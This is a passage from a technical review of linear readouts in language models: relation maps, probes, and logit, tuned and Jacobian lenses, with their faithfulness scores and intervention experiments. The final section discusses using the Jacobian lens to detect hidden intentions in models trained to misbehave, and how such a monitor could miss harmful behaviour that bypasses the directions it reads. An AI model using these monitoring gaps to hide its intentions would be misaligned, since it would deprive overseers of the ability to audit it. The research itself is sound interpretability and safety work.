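The Qwen3 8B result also depends heavily on the neutral prompt. The original wording gave 0.34, and adding a line break before the subject raised this to 0.66. Eight variants gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. The group tried these variants because the first result was low, so the Qwen3 figure in the table is weaker evidence than the one for OLMo.

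The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, did not help predict faithfulness in any of the seven models, with correlations ranging from −0.55 to about zero. A state can apparently favour many words related to the subject without making the answer to a particular question easy to read.

All this evidence is correlational. The lens shows that an answer is accessible without the relation, but not that the LRE uses the same information. Rohweder and colleagues also tuned each LRE on the same subjects they used to score it, which tends to inflate scores most for small relations. The 87.5% for capitals comes from fewer than ten test subjects. A few relations can also change the correlation considerably. It was only 0.42 before the group corrected a tokenization error in two relations about years.

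Salience and frequency may both be part of the explanation. If texts often mention Paris together with France, the model has more chances to learn the association during training, and it could then stand out more in the state for France. The controls did not include corpus frequency, so how much the lens adds beyond corpus frequency is unknown.

### The number of possible answers

Salience predicts faithfulness poorly when a relation has very few answers or very many. LREs for a landmark's continent, a person's university and the gender associated with a first name were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens score predicted. Those for fathers, mothers and CEOs were 26 to 38 points less faithful.

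The map's constant term can favour a whole group of answers, such as continents, so the subject's state only has to distinguish between a few. First names aren't mainly known for their gender, but the map only has to distinguish between two genders. Universities are a larger group, with 69 answers, but OLMo answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so with first-token scoring the map could match most answers without identifying any particular university.

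Small errors in a map's scores matter more when there are many possible answers. Suppose a map scores the right answer two units higher on average than each wrong one, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The right answer then gets the highest score 92% of the time if there are two possible answers, 53% if there are 24, and 13% if there are 900. A map for fathers could therefore carry as much information as one for capitals and still be right much less often. The same effect limits a single matrix that stores many associations.

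A relation can have a different answer for each subject, as country capitals do, without being hard to read. Across the 28 relations, the number of subjects per object was only weakly related to faithfulness (0.36). Word forms such as comparatives have a separate answer for almost every subject, yet they are among the easiest relations. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that linear maps fit one-to-one relations between word forms with no error in three models, but do not fit encyclopedic relations perfectly. Zero error is convincing only for pairs that weren't used to fit the map, because a linear map can match any few pairs exactly if their input vectors are linearly independent. In the same study, Hindi and Malayalam, which are closely tied to India, fit the map from countries to languages better than English does.

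A score that gives credit for partial success narrows the gap between relations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fitted affine maps by regression on three quarters of each relation's pairs. On the rest, they measured how much the map increased the subject state's cosine similarity to the object's state. In their examples, the increase was 0.62 for CEOs, 0.69 for fathers and 0.94 for a landmark's country. So the maps for people move the state in roughly the right direction, although they may only reach the region where names lie, without finding the right name. The measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations in four models, so the ranking of relations doesn't depend on using Jacobians.

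Lu and colleagues also asked the models about invented subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. One model answered "United States" when it should have declined. Across 15 relations, models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible object even for an unknown subject. But relations with a few common answers are also easier to guess, and the study's controls could not fully separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a model can give the right kind of answer for a linear relation without having stored a fact about the subject.

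### Fitting the map differently

An LRE comes from a handful of Jacobians, so a poor score may reflect the estimate and not the model. The probes of Valer and colleagues, which found linear readouts of a sentence's tense where LREs failed, learn from thousands of sentences and try to match the model's whole distribution over the possible answers. For a sentence with hidden state $h$, the probe gives answer $y$ the probability

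$$\hat p(y) = \frac{e^{w_y \cdot h + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{w_{y'} \cdot h + b_{y'}}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_y$ and constants $b_y$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own distribution $p$:

$$D = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "past", "present" and "future" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while the probe gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Both choose "past", so faithfulness counts this as full agreement, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

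These are the results for middle layers, where an F1 score of 1 means that probe and model always choose the same answer:

| Question about the sentence | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: divergence | Gemma 2 2B: F1 | Gemma 2 2B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.02 | above 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Whether a linear readout can answer a question depends on the model as well as the question. For tense and truth, a linear probe predicts the top answer almost as well in Gemma as in Llama, but matches the probabilities much less closely. For language, the probe fails on both measures in Gemma. Gemma itself is also much worse at identifying the language, with an F1 score of 0.59 compared with 0.97 for Llama.

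A probe can also succeed trivially if the model gives almost the same answer to every sentence, because the probe can then match it by always predicting that answer. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score, which approaches 1 when the model's answers hardly vary. The score was 0.91 when Gemma had to say whether a sentence was subjective, so a low divergence on that question means little. The same check would help with relations in which most subjects share one object.

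Asking for the language in Italian or Spanish instead of English lowered Gemma's F1 score by 12.5 points on average. In Llama, only the Italian wording had a noticeable effect, of 6.7 points.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on facts about named subjects, so their probes are closer to LREs. They tested five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters, on facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine map of rank 512 to predict the unembedding vector of the object's first token from the subject's state. They scored the map on new subjects by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

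At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people, 0.44 for films and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the other three categories. For people, the input embeddings already gave 0.44, before any layer had processed the name. A name such as "Giovanni" can suggest a birthplace and a language on its own. The increase from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence than the 0.69 alone that the model adds attributes of the particular person.

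The group repeated the test on three models with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model could recall. The probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of subjects, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 86% for the languages a person speaks to 35% for their place of birth, so it still varied widely between relations with more training data.

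In these three models, the probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network, and their scores fell only slightly at the end. In the main test, the best layer was often in the second half, though some relations, such as programming languages, peaked earlier in several models. By contrast, the LRE for an athlete's sport in GPT-J stopped working after about layer 17 of 28. Because probes still work in late layers, the attribute often seems to remain in the subject's state after the model has finished copying it, when Jacobians would become uninformative. However, the experiments used different models, and nobody has compared the two methods layer by layer on the same facts.

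The probes don't show whether the hardest relations could be read linearly with more data. The final dataset covered people's birthplace, gender, religion, language and occupation, but not their parents, and companies' founders but not their CEOs.

### When linearity must be shared

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same output distribution represent a given relation linearly or none do, even though their hidden states can differ.

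The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let $f(x)$ be the final hidden state for a text $x$ and $g(y)$ the unembedding vector of token $y$, so that the model gives the token a score of $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. For any invertible matrix $M$, a second model with

$$\tilde f(x) = M f(x), \qquad \tilde g(y) = (M^{-1})^\top g(y)$$

gives every token the same score. Now suppose that a relation $q$ is affine in the first model, so that adding its words to a subject $s$ changes the state according to $f(sq) = A f(s) + a$. In the second model,

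$$\tilde f(sq) = M A M^{-1}\, \tilde f(s) + M a$$

which is also affine.

The theorem extends this to all models with the same outputs, including those with hidden states of different lengths. Such models must be related by an invertible linear map, except in the parts of their vectors that never affect a score, which could differ in any way. For example, if a component of the subject's state has no influence on the next token, another model could have its cube instead and make identical predictions, but a relation that depended linearly on the original component would no longer be linear. The proof therefore requires that the relation's linearity depend only on components that affect scores.

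This implies that the gap between capitals and fathers could follow from what the model predicts, rather than from how one model happens to arrange its vectors. That would also help explain why relations that are easy to read in GPT-J tend to be easy in other models. But the theorem assumes that models make identical predictions over the same vocabulary, whereas real models only approximate one another's predictions and often use different vocabularies. The theorem also applies to final-layer states, while an LRE usually starts from a middle layer.

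Marconato and colleagues explain why linearity could be widespread, but not why it arises or which relations have it. They also note that models show some regularities their theorem doesn't guarantee. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest", even though equivalent models could distort this pattern in components that don't affect the output. They suggest that the training algorithm, architecture or width may also favour linear structure.

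## What a linear readout shows about the mechanism

Suppose an affine map turns the hidden state at "Davis" into "trumpet", and also gives the right instrument for musicians it was not built from. People often draw four conclusions from such a result at once, but each needs its own evidence:

- The answer is linearly readable from the state. For this, a linear map has to give the right answers for new subjects, and do better than guessing from common answers or from parts of the name.
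- The model uses the information that the map reads. This takes an intervention: changing the state along the map's directions must change the model's answer as the map predicts.
- The model's step from subject to answer is close to linear. A map trained on correct answers can't establish this. The map has to come from the model's own computation and hold across many subjects.
- The model stored the fact and looked it up linearly. To show this, researchers have to go back to the point before the state contained the fact, and find a linear operation on the name that retrieves it.

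The LRE's Jacobians and edits test the middle two claims. Even for relations where the LRE works well, its unscaled slope underestimates how much the final state changes between subjects, so "close to linear" describes the ranking of answers better than the size of the change.

### Three lenses for any hidden state

An LRE reads one relation. More general readouts turn any hidden state $h$ into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. All of them end with the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and they differ in the vector they pass on:

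| Readout | Vector | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h$ | no map |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ | training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h$ | derivatives averaged over general text |
| LRE for relation $r$ | $\beta W_r h + b_r$ | derivatives for a few example subjects |

The final state equals $h$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that addition to zero. If the later layers add something with a nonzero average, the readout is biased towards certain tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports a bias of 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token.

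Their tuned lens corrects for this with one affine map per layer, trained to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. Since the training targets are the model's own outputs, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens predicts the final output much better than the logit lens does, but it can hide intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on a question that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

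The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, uses the average effect of a state on the final states at its own position and all later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The lens averages over 1,000 text sequences, so it picks out what a state tends to make the model write across many contexts. On the same question, it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". It found known intermediate answers more often than the other two lenses did on all six sets of test prompts.

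Removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to an intermediate answer changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either of the other two lenses. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in most layers. A readout can therefore predict the next token well without identifying the directions the model computes with. The tuned lens does identify some of those directions. In one layer of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model.

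### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. They then swapped the strengths of the "Spanish" and "French" directions and left the rest of the state unchanged.

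After the swap, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages. Continuing in Spanish requires identifying the language, so the model presumably uses some other representation for that task. A model can therefore use a readable piece of information for some tasks and not for others.

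Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers hardly changed performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it lowered performance on open trivia questions to well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same knowledge might therefore pass through readable directions when the model answers an open question and bypass them when it answers a multiple-choice one. The difference could also arise because producing a name is harder than recognising one.

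Probes can also pick up far more than the model uses. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues used average hidden states to build a probe for the unspoken intermediate answer. They then split the probe into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's probe changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also held the relevant lens directions at their normal values.

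A readout can fail even though the model has the information. Sonnet 4.5 can wrap a text at the right column, which requires keeping track of line length, but no numbers appear in the lens until the model is asked for the length. In Ravfogel and colleagues' frozen-embedding control, the models could recall every fact, but a readout from the subject's embedding stayed at chance because the facts were stored in other weights. Readouts from the same models' hidden states did moderately well.

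Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the map fails for company CEOs because the model decodes them nonlinearly. The map could also fail because the state it reads does not yet contain the CEO's name.

### Control tasks for trained probes

A trained probe can also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success may come from memorising.

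Testing a probe on new people prevents it from scoring well by memorising whole names, but it can still use parts of names, for example by learning that people called Giovanni are often Italian. A control task for facts could assign a random country to each first name and test the probe on new people with those first names. The score would show how much the probe can learn from the first name alone. Even if the probe does much better on the real facts than on the control task (high selectivity), this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

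### A linear step inside a nonlinear mechanism

The geometric model of Ana and Ben shows how little a perfect linear readout may reveal. No linear map from the sum of person and relation can answer all four questions. But if we fix the relation to "born in", the feed-forward layer copies the birthplace block of the person's vector $s$ and sets the workplace block to zero. For both people, its output is then exactly

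$$F(s) = P_{\text{birth}}\, s$$

where $P_{\text{birth}}$ is a matrix that copies out the birthplace block. The Jacobian is the same matrix for Ana and Ben, the constant is zero, and an LRE built from these Jacobians would be perfectly faithful. The nonlinear part of the mechanism is the choice between $P_{\text{birth}}$ and $P_{\text{work}}$, which a map for a single relation cannot detect.

The lookup before this step can also be nonlinear. In Pythia 2.8B, a linear readout worked well only after early feed-forward layers had combined an athlete's first name and surname nonlinearly. An LRE usually starts from a middle layer, after much of this processing. An LRE with high faithfulness therefore describes how the model gets from an enriched state to an answer, but not how the attribute entered that state.

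### Linear readings of the weights

Readings of the weights themselves come closer to the question of storage because they don't need a hidden state. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and $W_U$ the unembedding. With attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues reduce to a sum of linear paths. With only one layer, there are two kinds:

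$$W_U W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Two tables each have one row and one column per vocabulary entry. The first describes the direct path from the current token to the prediction, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which. The second contains, for one attention head, the score that each attended token contributes to each possible output.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends this approach to the other weights of a transformer, including the feed-forward matrices and the matrices that set attention. It treats an attention head's value and output matrices together as a transition matrix from one token to another. If the entry from "France" to "Paris" in this matrix is high, the weights contain a linear association between the two.

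A deep model may not use that entry, because the head may receive a state that no longer resembles the embedding of "France", and later layers may change the head's output before the unembedding. Such tables also describe a fully trained model less accurately than one early in training, because the weights drift away from simple corpus statistics. To show that the entry holds the fact, researchers would have to remove the entry and find that the model can no longer recall the capital of France but is otherwise little changed.

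### The constant carries the relation

If an LRE reproduces the model's answers, one can still ask which part of the map does the work. Rohweder and colleagues took pairs of maps apart and recombined them in OLMo-3-7B. They kept the constant of one relation and replaced its slope with the slope of another relation that has the same subjects:

$$\beta W_{\text{largest city}}\, s + b_{\text{capital}}$$

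They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. For Australia, the combined map could give Canberra or Sydney. They did the same with the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how often the result was the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant:

| Constant from | Own slope | Slope of the paired relation | Slope from "is known for" | No slope |
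|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The map for capitals still gave 12 capitals when it used the slope for largest cities. The constant thus seems to contain most of the information about the relation, while the slope supplies what the model associates with the subject. When the group used the "is known for" readout of a different country, the map gave no right answers. The results were similar when the group estimated the constants from 500 random sets of other subjects, with the borrowed slope reducing the number of right answers by at most two on average.

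The slope still depends somewhat on the relation. A slope from a prompt about currencies preserved only 6 of the 12 correct capitals, while the slope for largest cities, whose answers are also cities, preserved 11.

This pattern differs from the geometric model of Ana and Ben, where the constant is zero and the slope determines the relation, so exchanging slopes would turn a birthplace into a workplace. In OLMo, the scores behave more like a sum of one part for the subject and one for the relation, as in the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues. A sum is enough to distinguish Canberra from Sydney if the constant for capitals raises the scores of capital cities, but it could not distinguish Ana from Ben, because their birthplaces and workplaces come from the same two cities.

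None of the tested pairs shares its answers in this way, so the result may not apply to relations that do. The father and mother relations at least have answers of the same kind, but testing them was impossible because their maps almost never give the right name. Rohweder and colleagues also chose $\beta = 3$ after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that used many of the same subjects.

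### Different relations, similar maps

Christ and colleagues tested how specific the maps are by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Unlike the original LREs, their maps were trained on the true objects, so the scores measure correct answers rather than agreement with the model. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several also scored above 70% on another.

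Christ and colleagues expanded the dataset to 79 relations, many of them deliberately similar, to study the overlap. The maps formed groups. A map for one relation whose answers are countries often worked for other such relations, including a landmark's country, and maps for opposites of adjectives and nouns were also partly interchangeable. The same groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country connected with this", more than they represent particular relations.

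The recombination test suggests a simple explanation for this. If the constant raises the scores of all countries and the slope adds whatever the model associates with the subject, one map should find the country for many kinds of subject. A map for a person's country of birth might then give the country most strongly connected with that person. We can distinguish the country of birth from the most strongly connected country only by testing people who are best known for living outside their country of birth.

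Some of the overlaps are weaker evidence. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait each reached about 65% on the others' subjects, but these relations have very few possible answers. Other overlaps came mainly from copying. The map for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

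Christ and colleagues also found that the maps share enough structure to compress heavily. Stored separately, 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. They replaced these with a tensor network, in which each relation's matrix is a weighted mixture of a few small shared matrices:

$$W_r = P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_k c_k(r)\, T_k\Big) P_{\text{in}}$$

This network, with fewer than a million parameters, scored higher than separately trained low-rank maps. But high accuracy on the training pairs can be partly due to memorisation. On new subjects from the 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

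The network could also produce maps for relations left out of its training, but only if a training relation was so similar to the new one that their maps were interchangeable. Arithmetic was the exception, since after training on operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the network averaged 96% on operations it had not seen. Arithmetic relations vary in a regular way, which may be why a linear formula can extend to new ones.

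### Errors in what the scores measure

Readouts are usually counted as correct if they match the first token of the answer, which can overstate their accuracy. For example, OLMo output "University" for 54 of 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues measured what fraction of each relation's objects have the same first token as another object. It was 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, and it exceeded 25% in six of the 47 relations.

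A more extreme error affected the scores for the years in which presidents were born or elected. The tokenizer put a separate space token before each year, so both the model and the map predicted a space, and faithfulness was 100%. With the space moved into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. First-token scoring can also be too strict, because it counts "Delhi" as wrong if the dataset lists "New Delhi".

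Names cause a different problem, because the model may associate a name with someone or something else. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token in the readout was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a related word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing services. For the actor Barry Sobel, the readout gave words that fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control, which automates machine tools.

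In such cases the readout may describe the state correctly, and the error comes from the model misidentifying the subject. Rohweder and colleagues therefore recommend scoring complete answers and checking which entity the model has identified. Until researchers do both, a low score for an obscure person is poor evidence of nonlinearity, and they can't infer much about recall from a high score for universities.

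### What successful edits and monitoring add

Defenders of linear methods can reply that a readout can identify part of the mechanism without reproducing all of it. If a small edit along the readout's directions changes the answer predictably, the readout has identified a variable that influences the model. LRE edits change answers this way for many relations, including some for which the LREs predict answers poorly.

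The Jacobian lens extends this evidence to steps that never appear in the text. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 first has to identify the animal as a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

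The model seems to have used the animal to find the number of legs, because swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the final answer did. This helps answer the objection that the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6".

The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps ranked the intended answer first, rising to 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. These edits are good evidence that the model uses linearly readable concepts as inputs to later steps, but they don't show that those steps are linear. The model still needs some lookup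 to get from "China" to "Beijing".

A readout can be useful for monitoring even if nobody knows how the model stored the information. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to find signs of hidden intentions in models they had trained to misbehave. They consider it a useful addition to other auditing tools but do not claim it is enough on its own to monitor a model.

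A monitor that uses a linear readout can miss anything the readout cannot represent. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so for "photosynthesis" it gives only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour might become as automatic as continuing a Spanish text and no longer pass through the directions the lens reads.
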